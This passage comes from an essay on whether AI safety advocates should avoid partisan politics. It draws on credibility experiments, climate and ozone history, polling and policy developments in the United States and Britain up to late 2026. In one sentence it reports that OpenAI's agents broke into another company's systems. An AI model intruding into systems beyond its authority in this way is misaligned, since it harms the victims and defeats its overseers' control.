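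Endorsing a candidate is an unusually strong political act. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) studied a more common one, posting about politics on Twitter. They showed each of 1,704 Americans five invented academics who varied in sex, field, seniority, university and politics. A short biography and a real post that had attracted a lot of attention signalled each academic's politics. Respondents rated each academic's credibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in credibility from a politically neutral academic.

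| Academic's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Little difference | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Little difference | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. In both parties, respondents penalised academics on the other side, and the penalty grew with the strength of the post. Democrats penalised Republican academics more than Republicans penalised Democratic ones. This difference may reflect the posts as much as the voters, since each category relied on a single post and the strong Republican one may have been more provocative.

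Alabrese and colleagues found little sign that it helps for experts to stick to their own subject, as advocates of abstention often say they should. Academics whose field matched the topic of their political post did no better or worse than the others. In a further task, every respondent saw an economist discussing economic research. When the research found that certain policies had damaged migrants' health, Republicans rated the economist 12% less credible than one who discussed uncontroversial economic theory. Describing the economist as an "advocate for equality" lowered the rating by another 5%, and "proud patriot" raised it by about the same amount. So most of the loss came from the finding itself, which an economist can do little about without being dishonest.

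Scientists seem to somewhat overestimate how much trust they lose by expressing political opinions on social media. When the researchers asked 128 scientists to guess the loss, the average guess was 30%, but the measured loss was just under 17%. If AI researchers share this tendency, some of them are holding back more than they need to.

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues ran in 2014 and published in 2017, which one of them described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a biography and one Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Depending on the version, he reported new evidence, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general terms or recommended a particular policy. His credibility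 held up even when he argued for limiting emissions from coal power stations. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and the drop was small, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

The coal result fits poorly with a simple version of premise 2, because Democrats supported limiting coal emissions far more than Republicans did in 2014. This may be partly because conservatives already considered Dr Wilson less credible when he only reported evidence, so advocacy had less room to lower his credibility. The post was also mild. It promoted an interview that respondents never saw, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the study but didn't want colleagues to take it as a "green light" to say anything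 they liked.

Some of the same researchers later compared controversial and uncontroversial proposals on four topics. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) give the revised figures in *Correction*. Compared with only providing information, making a controversial proposal about flu lowered a scientist's credibility score by 0.38, while making an uncontroversial one raised it by 0.22. But a controversial proposal about severe weather raised the score by 0.26, and one about climate change made almost no difference. Controversy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a proposal will harm a scientist's credibility.

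Zhang reconciles the endorsement result with Kotcher's using a scale proposed by Donner, which runs from reporting facts to urging people to use particular political tactics. Recommending a policy falls in the middle, and telling people how to vote is close to the far end. The scale fits these two studies well, but the economist who lost credibility for discussing migrants' health was near the factual end. Credibility seems to depend on what the audience already associates with a subject as well as on how hard the scientist pushes.

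All this gives the Washington advocate a good reason not to endorse candidates, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the automation tax. If Republicans see the tax as an ordinary proposal about AI, supporting it should do little damage to her credibility, as with Dr Wilson and coal. If they already see it as a Democratic project, she should expect a result closer to the economist's 12%. She could find out which is true fairly cheaply by showing some Republicans a warning about AI together with her support for the tax, and others the warning alone.

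### How climate change became partisan

A party label can build up over decades, far longer than the few minutes an experiment lasts. The case that people in AI safety worry about most is climate change, which began with a good deal of agreement between the parties. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". He signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it within months.

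Oil, coal and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory emissions cuts. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to persuade journalists and the public that climate science was uncertain. Politicians' objections to the cost of cutting emissions were not yet partisan. In 1997, before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

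The parties' voters were also close together at that point. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. About ten years later, the gap was roughly 30 percentage points. In between, Al Gore had championed Kyoto as vice-president, run for president as a Democrat and released a very successful climate film. Republican politicians were slower than Republican voters to split from Democrats on the issue. John McCain ran for president in 2008 on a plan to cap emissions, and in 2009 eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do so.

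The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured how often politicians from each party appeared in American news coverage of climate change and compared the timing with polls. Democrats' messages were more common than Republicans', and scepticism among Republican voters tended to rise after Democrats' messages increased. Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republicans had been reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders.

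This is probably the best historical evidence for premise 2, though the order of events can't prove causation. Democrats talked about climate change most when they were trying to pass laws, and Republicans may have disliked the laws themselves. Industry's influence is also hard to detect by counting who appears in the news, because companies can work through politicians, think tanks and talk radio.

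The finding gives less support to premise 3, that advocates can prevent the association by how they behave. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* says that climate activists took up every fashionable cause, which confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a left-wing package, but it gives no evidence that this changed many minds. The Democrats in Merkley and Stecula's account were politicians talking about climate change itself. Al Gore would still have spoken about it even if climate scientists had never mentioned another cause.

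Britain's main parties took longer to split over climate change than America's did. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, which set a legally binding target for cutting emissions, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. No Conservative leader promised to repeal it until 2025. The science was much the same in both countries, as were many of the costs, so neither made a party split inevitable. Britain's smaller fossil fuel lobby and Conservative leaders who wanted to look green may explain the difference.

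### Why the ozone layer was different

People who want to keep AI out of party politics often point to the protection of the ozone layer as the success climate campaigners should have copied. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

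Ozone depletion was much cheaper to solve than climate change. A few companies made the chemicals responsible, and most people would notice only a different refrigerator or spray can, while cutting carbon emissions means changing how people heat their homes, travel and make steel. American officials estimated that the ozone treaty's benefits to the United States would greatly exceed its costs, mainly because it would prevent skin cancers.

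Substitutes also changed what industry wanted. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, opposed regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a treaty would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Without an industry paying for a long campaign against limits, politicians had less reason to oppose them. Oil companies had no comparable replacement for oil.

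The evidence also helped. Satellite maps of the Antarctic ozone hole were easy to understand, and the link to skin cancer made the danger personal. Not everyone was convinced, though, and Reagan's interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead.

Any of these differences could have kept the parties in agreement, however the campaigners behaved. It also helped that the parties were less hostile to each other in 1987 than they became later. The ozone case therefore can't show that restraint works. To show that, we'd need to compare two similar campaigns, one disciplined and one not, that faced similar costs and opponents.

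AI looks more like climate change than like chlorofluorocarbons in the cost of limits and the lack of substitutes. Strict limits would take large profits from companies that have plenty of money for lobbying and no obvious safer product that would earn as much. A serious accident might build support for limits on AI, as the ozone hole did for limits on chlorofluorocarbons, but people could also blame it on one careless company and ignore the general danger.

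### Has opinion on AI split?

If premise 2 already applied to AI, Republicans should be losing interest in the danger as Democrats take it up, but polls so far don't show this. Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The gap closed because Democrats had become much more worried.

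Democrats now seem more worried about AI than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, they were much more likely than Republicans to think that AI was developing too fast, though about half of Republicans thought so too. Pew asked a different question, so the figures don't form a single trend, but Republican worry looks fairly steady across the two polls. As with inflation, part of the gap may reflect which party holds the presidency, so it could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

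Most voters in both parties want AI to be regulated, and the 2026 polls differ mainly in how much their wording widens the gap between the parties. A campaigner who wants Republican support would do well to talk about protecting people and avoid framing regulation as a question of the size of government.

None of these polls asked whether AI might cause human extinction or escape human control. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, scams or electricity prices. The results therefore show broad support for rules in both parties, but they are weaker evidence of how either party would receive the warning that the abstention stance is meant to protect.

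Politicians have divided more than voters, although not neatly by party. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, in a reply to a reader who saw the right as uniformly pro-industry, names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans with serious worries about AI. It also says that many people on the left dismiss AI as a scam, which would make them poor allies for a campaign about AI's power. Some Trump administration officials already treat AI safety advocates as hostile, but a Republican voter looking for the party line can find prominent Republicans on both sides.

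That confusion gives AI advocates some protection, but it may not last. Half of the adults in Pew's July 2026 survey agreed with neither party on AI, and a clear cue can sway people most when they have no settled party position. Democrats are expected to use their new majorities to hold hearings on AI accidents from early 2027. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, the hearings' effect will depend on how many Republicans visibly join in and whether Republican voters hear about AI mainly from Democrats.

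## What access to government the stance gained, and how long it lasted

Defenders of abstention can point to the period between May and November 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives publicly warned of extinction from AI, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced models. If presenting the issue as scientific and non-partisan brought this about, that is a large benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of silence. But ChatGPT had been released the previous November, and ministers had their own reasons to start asking about AI.

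### The openings of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. The center wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who worried about severe risks could see how many experts agreed with them. The statement achieved that, but it committed nobody to a policy.

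Leaving out policy probably brought in more signatures. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with existential risk, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, but the heads of the three companies did not. All three signed the later sentence, which asked nothing of them. Neither text favored a political party, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of making no demands. The abstention stance is less strict, because it allows advocates to call for treaties and licensing.

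Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Governments also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, which Bengio chairs, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreements were enforceable. Presenting AI risk as a non-party issue probably helped, because a Conservative government could take it up without seeming to adopt its opponents' cause. But Sunak also wanted to make Britain a centre of the AI industry, and a summit served that aim regardless of what advocates did.

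Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government announced in April, a month before the extinction statement. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute during the week of the summit, and it became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institutes gave both governments staff who could examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account, though neither institute could stop a release. The scientific half of the stance probably did matter here, because a testing body needs people known for technical work. Both institutes hired such people. The American one made Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, its head of AI safety, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

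Executive Order 14110, signed by Joe Biden on 30 October 2023, was the only one of these gains that legally bound AI companies. It required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to share safety test results with the government. Staying out of partisan politics explains little of this, because the order also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection, which people who take the stance would mostly leave alone. The White House presented it all as one programme. In London two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that a faulty algorithm that takes away an old man's health cover is an existential threat to him.

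The remaining gain was staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which calls itself nonpartisan, pays technologists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In October 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen of its fellows working on AI. A fellow might draft questions for a hearing, or explain to a senator which models a bill's definition would cover. Few Republican offices would accept free staff from a group they regarded as Democratic, so neutrality was probably necessary for these placements. They also required money for salaries. It's hard to trace any particular rule to a fellow's work.

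### What else was happening

The order of events suggests that neutrality was not the main reason for this access. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to discuss AI risks on 4 May 2023, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Both meetings came before the extinction statement. AI safety researchers had mostly kept out of party politics for about a decade, and no prime minister had held a summit on their subject. ChatGPT changed that by letting millions of people try a capable system for themselves. The researchers' neutrality was not new, so it can't by itself explain the sudden change. It may have helped once ministers went looking for people who had thought about the danger, because neither party yet had much reason to avoid these researchers.

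The effect of the signatories' prestige is harder to separate from the effect of their neutrality. Zhang's experiment with *Nature* suggests that a famous scientist who campaigned for one party would carry less weight with the other. But Hinton never hid his opinions. In 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister, Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, because he expected AI to take many ordinary jobs. That advice was much more radical than an automation tax, and he doesn't seem to have lost his audience over it, though few advocates have a reputation like his.

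Philanthropic money also went to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's order. RAND is nonpartisan, but its president, Jason Matheny, had recently worked in Biden's White House, and that connection may have mattered more than RAND's neutrality. Some people in the community now think that relying on one administration this way helped turn the next one against them.

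The AI companies had influence as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and some critics suspected that he wanted rules his smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Apart from Biden's order, governments mostly settled for measures the companies had agreed to, such as voluntary testing. Advocates who gained access to officials in 2023 were often asking for something the companies already accepted, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have done against company opposition.

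### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, offers a better test. It began approaching British politicians in late 2024, after the excitement of Bletchley had faded. It told them plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asked each to support a statement publicly. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes a public stance as a signal to others that a politician understands the problem and cares about it.

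Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number of supporters at more than 125 on 30 July 2026. The best breakdown, in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, covers the 125 who had signed by 5 May. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split about evenly between the Commons and the Lords. The signatories in the Commons made up roughly 7% of its members.

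The politicians who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* endorsed a milder position than ControlAI's own. *Campaign Statement* first recalls that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction a global priority, referring to the 2023 statement. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but doesn't ask for a ban. The supporters include John McDonnell from the Labour left, Sir Desmond Swayne from the Conservative right, several Greens and Scottish nationalists, and Baroness Foster, who used to lead Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionists.

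According to lgonza, about three staff did this work, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign, nearly half signed after the meeting. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. These favourable comparisons deserve some caution because lgonza belongs to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Supporting a detailed bill is also riskier for a politician than signing four general sentences.

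The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, which lgonza takes as evidence that organising within one party is fragile. But the network hadn't become less popular among Conservative MPs. Its members made up about 37% of them at its peak and about 40% of the 121 left after the election. The network shrank because its party lost the election, which it could have done little to prevent.

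ControlAI's results support part of the abstention stance. The group avoided party ties and unrelated causes, and it won supporters from across the political spectrum. It also talked about extinction from the first meeting, so advocates may not need to present the risk as a dry technical problem to be heard. But talking about extinction may not work as well outside private briefings. In a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, people were less willing to act after reading about extinction than after reading about any other AI harm tested. Nobody ran a matching campaign that also backed an automation tax, so we can't tell how many signatures ControlAI would have lost by backing one.

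Support from backbenchers has not yet produced a law. In March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has since rejected this "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that ControlAI also wrote a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help.

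That help did not come. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Only 93 members at Westminster had signed the milder statement by May, so if the two lists mostly overlap, ControlAI lost surprisingly few signatories by asking for a ban.

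The AI industry concentrates on ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The gap isn't proof of undue influence, because ministers have good reasons to meet companies and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. But the campaign's supporters mostly lack ministers' control over the parliamentary timetable.

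Burnham's own language has since changed considerably. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would seek a "Manchester compact" on it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems that summer, and Burnham cited the view of the government's AI institute that AI could outrun human control. The break-in and the institute's view probably account for more of the change than any briefing did.

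### What survived a change of party

The institute Burnham cited is the one Sunak's Conservative government founded. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three years after its founding, it was advising a Labour prime minister on loss of control, which is the kind of durability the abstention stance is meant to produce.

American gains did not last as well. Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months before Donald Trump revoked it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but never finalized it, so the duty to report ended with the order. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission gave more weight to national security and to protecting American companies from foreign regulation.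 It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

Weak legal foundations explain part of this. *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, from FedScoop, points out that Congress never formally authorised the American institute, so Lutnick could change it without a vote. But the British institute has no AI law supporting it either, because successive governments have promised one and not passed it. It survived because the incoming party agreed with the outgoing one about its purpose. This supports the first premise of the argument for abstention, that adequate policy needs support from both parties. It doesn't show that advocates' silence on other subjects produced the British agreement, and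 British parties were already less divided than American ones on many scientific issues.

Some of what the United States lost has returned in a weaker form. In June 2026 the White House issued an order asking companies for early access to their models, FedScoop reports. But Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Officials who had dismissed the earlier policy became interested again once models could carry out serious cyberattacks, even though advocates had not become more neutral.

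### The bipartisan record of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes binding federal duties for companies that have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable) and earn at least $500 million a year. The draft would also have given the American institute a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it. In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop models, but they could still have regulated how people use them.

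Industry associations supported the draft, while trade unions and consumer groups attacked its limits on state law. Prominent AI safety groups also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the largest, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that these advertisements ignored what the draft would have done for safety. Leicht liked the draft but thought it would probably have failed anyway, and that the groups had a defensible reason to wait for a better deal. Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, was among the House Democrats who said the draft couldn't be a basis for productive dialogue. People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about how much state regulation to give up for a federal law.

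The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

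Anyone who thinks Republicans have already rejected AI safety would not expect Obernolte to be a partner on it. He voted against certifying the 2020 election result, and Trump has endorsed him several times. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) traces his interest in AI to an Apple II computer that his father bought him when he was eight, so little of it can be credited to advocates' restraint. That restraint may have helped to keep the subject respectable enough for him to work on with a Democrat, but by 2026 some of the most visible safety groups, far from staying out of politics, were running attack advertisements alongside unions and child-safety campaigners.

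Obernolte's partnership with Trahan may not survive the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. In January, Democrats take over the committee handling the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*), and any bill Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

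Trahan would still need Republican votes, though fewer than the first election counts suggested. Later results gave Democrats 56 Senate seats instead of 52, so an ordinary bill needs four Republican senators rather than eight, and overriding a veto needs eleven rather than fifteen. Democrats also have at least 259 House seats, up to 31 short of the number needed for an override there. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that getting 67 might require weakening the rules until they are of little use. If Trahan gives up Obernolte's support for a stronger text, her bill may pass only the House.

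Cross-party interest continues in the House, where Democrats and Republicans launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems fail. One-party proposals have advanced no further than the FRONTIER Act. The bills to ban superintelligence that Democrats and Bernie Sanders introduced in September are also in committee.

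The White House has preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord there on internal testing, outside audits and oversight by company boards. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the accord as voluntary. The companies accepted in principle several of the measures in the FRONTIER Act, but no regulator can fine them for abandoning those measures. Trump then set up a task force and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

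The main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk are state laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which have Democratic legislatures. They are in the last row of this table for comparison, because passing them didn't require national bipartisan support.

| Measure | Meetings, statements and promises | Binding rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Signatures from leading scientists and company heads | None | Campaigners still use it |
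| Bletchley summit | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; voluntary testing | None | Later summits moved away from safety |
| British AI institute | Testing and advice to ministers | None | Operating under a new name |
| American AI institute | Testing and voluntary standards | None | Renamed twice, with a small budget |
| Placed fellows | Expert staff in Congress and agencies | None clearly traceable to them | Influence hard to measure |
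| Executive Order 14110 | Guidance for federal agencies | Reporting and sharing of test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| ControlAI's British campaign | More than 125 supporters; two debates in the Lords | None | Government opposes a ban |
| Trahan and Obernolte's draft | Sponsors from both parties | None | Split into separate bills, none of them law |
| FRONTIER Act | Sponsors from both parties | None | Trahan rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte |
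| White House accord | Company promises on testing, audits and boards | None | Voluntary; task force still at work |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not applicable | Safety duties for frontier developers | On the books; Congress could still override them |

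## How AI safety acquired a partisan label anyway

In July 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In September 2026 Donald Trump listed fears of an AI takeover among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left". The third premise of the argument for abstention is that advocates can prevent such labelling by how they behave. Whether they can depends on how the label got attached each time and whether different behaviour would have stopped it.

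### Three routes to a label

A warning can pick up a party label in at least three ways. Suppose the Washington advocate proposes a bill to license powerful models. An opponent of the bill, such as an official, may call her group left-wing. People may also associate her policies with Democrats because a new federal agency sounds like something Democrats would want. Or they may judge her by her allies and donors. If a large Democratic donor pays her staff, some Republicans will assume the bill is partisan without reading it.

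She has a good deal of control over whom she hires, some over what she proposes and very little over what officials say about her. The routes also overlap, since an official who wants to label her partisan will look for a donor or a clause to cite. Premise 3 depends on the assumption that he will persuade fewer people without such material.

### "AI safety" and "woke AI"

The phrase "AI safety" came into use in the 2010s among researchers who worried about existential risk, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). Its meaning then broadened as ethics researchers drew attention to biased algorithms in policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT appeared, companies added "guardrails" to stop their products from repeating lies and hate speech, and people called that safety too.

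Some guardrails worked badly. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black founding fathers, and many conservatives took this as proof that technology companies were building left-wing politics into AI. Axios credits Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, with leading an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of such guardrails.

Here the label came from the content of policies that the researchers warning about extinction hadn't made. They hadn't designed Google's image generator, and many had deliberately kept their distance from AI ethics. That distance didn't help much, because most people who heard "AI safety" had no reason to know the phrase covered two separate movements.

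A more specific name than "AI safety" might have helped. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Advocates could easily have made a similar distinction earlier, though they couldn't have stopped companies from using the word "safety".

### Biden's order and the Republican platform

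Biden's order of October 2023 covered both meanings of AI safety: it required companies to report safety test results and also addressed discrimination. That December, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on Day One", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. His complaint there was about speech, not the reporting requirement.

The Republican National Committee's platform, dated 8 July in Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, made the repeal party policy but didn't specify which of the order's ideas it considered radical. Defense One (2024) lists among the order's results a rule on discrimination by AI systems in health programmes, which seems a likelier target than safety testing. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that every American should be worried if Trump's campaign considered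 the national security safeguards radical.

So the safety rules may have acquired the label partly from the provisions around them, but a narrower order would still have had opponents. TIME also quotes the investor Ben Horowitz, who attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the computing threshold that determined which developers had to report. He promised to support candidates who agreed with him. His objection was to the safety rules themselves, not to the provisions on discrimination.

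In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Biden "quickly politicized this issue" by issuing such a large order unilaterally, and that this derailed growing bipartisan interest in legislation. Later events give him some support. Trump's administration asked companies for early access to their models in 2026, and Republicans seem to have found the idea more acceptable because it came from a Republican president. But the president's party wasn't the only difference, since the 2026 request was also voluntary.

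The split did not come from voters. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Americans in June 2024, a few weeks before the Republican Party adopted its platform. It found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over a race to build extremely powerful AI.

### Vance's speech in Paris

In his Paris speech of February 2025, JD Vance declined to talk about AI safety and made two accusations. The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) shows him arguing that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the company. He also accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to promote "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that made George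 Washington black.

Plenty of people on the left also make the accusation about dominant companies. The accusation about social agendas is the partisan one, and Vance took it from the row over Google's image generator a year earlier. The label came from an opponent, who drew on content that AI safety advocates hadn't produced. Neither accusation is about whether humans could lose control of AI, so a better technical case would probably not have changed the speech.

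Vance also spent several minutes on jobs, promising American workers a say and assuring them that AI would never replace human beings. Advocates who stay out of economic questions leave claims like this unanswered.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. At this point Sacks's accusation was about greed rather than party allegiance.

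The party label followed within a week. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that this was all anyone needed to know, then accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. The California law Anthropic had backed requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and has little to do with the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

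Hoffman, an ally, had therefore given an opponent something to use against Anthropic, which could hardly have prevented him from posting. Anthropic did try to counter the partisan label. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), its chief executive called for "policy over politics" and pointed out that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan and hired both Republicans and Democrats. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, but so had 99 senators. Amodei also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

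This didn't persuade Sacks. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he was calling Anthropic "left-wing" and accusing it of keeping Democratic staff to lobby for "the old Biden AI agenda".

Anthropic is an imperfect test of premise 3, because its conduct was less neutral than Amodei's statement suggests. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reports that Amodei called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election and that Anthropic later hired three officials from Biden's administration. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. During that dispute someone leaked a memo in which Amodei accused other AI leaders of giving Trump "dictator-style" praise, according to Tangermann. Anyone trying to follow the abstention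 stance would have avoided putting such insults in writing.

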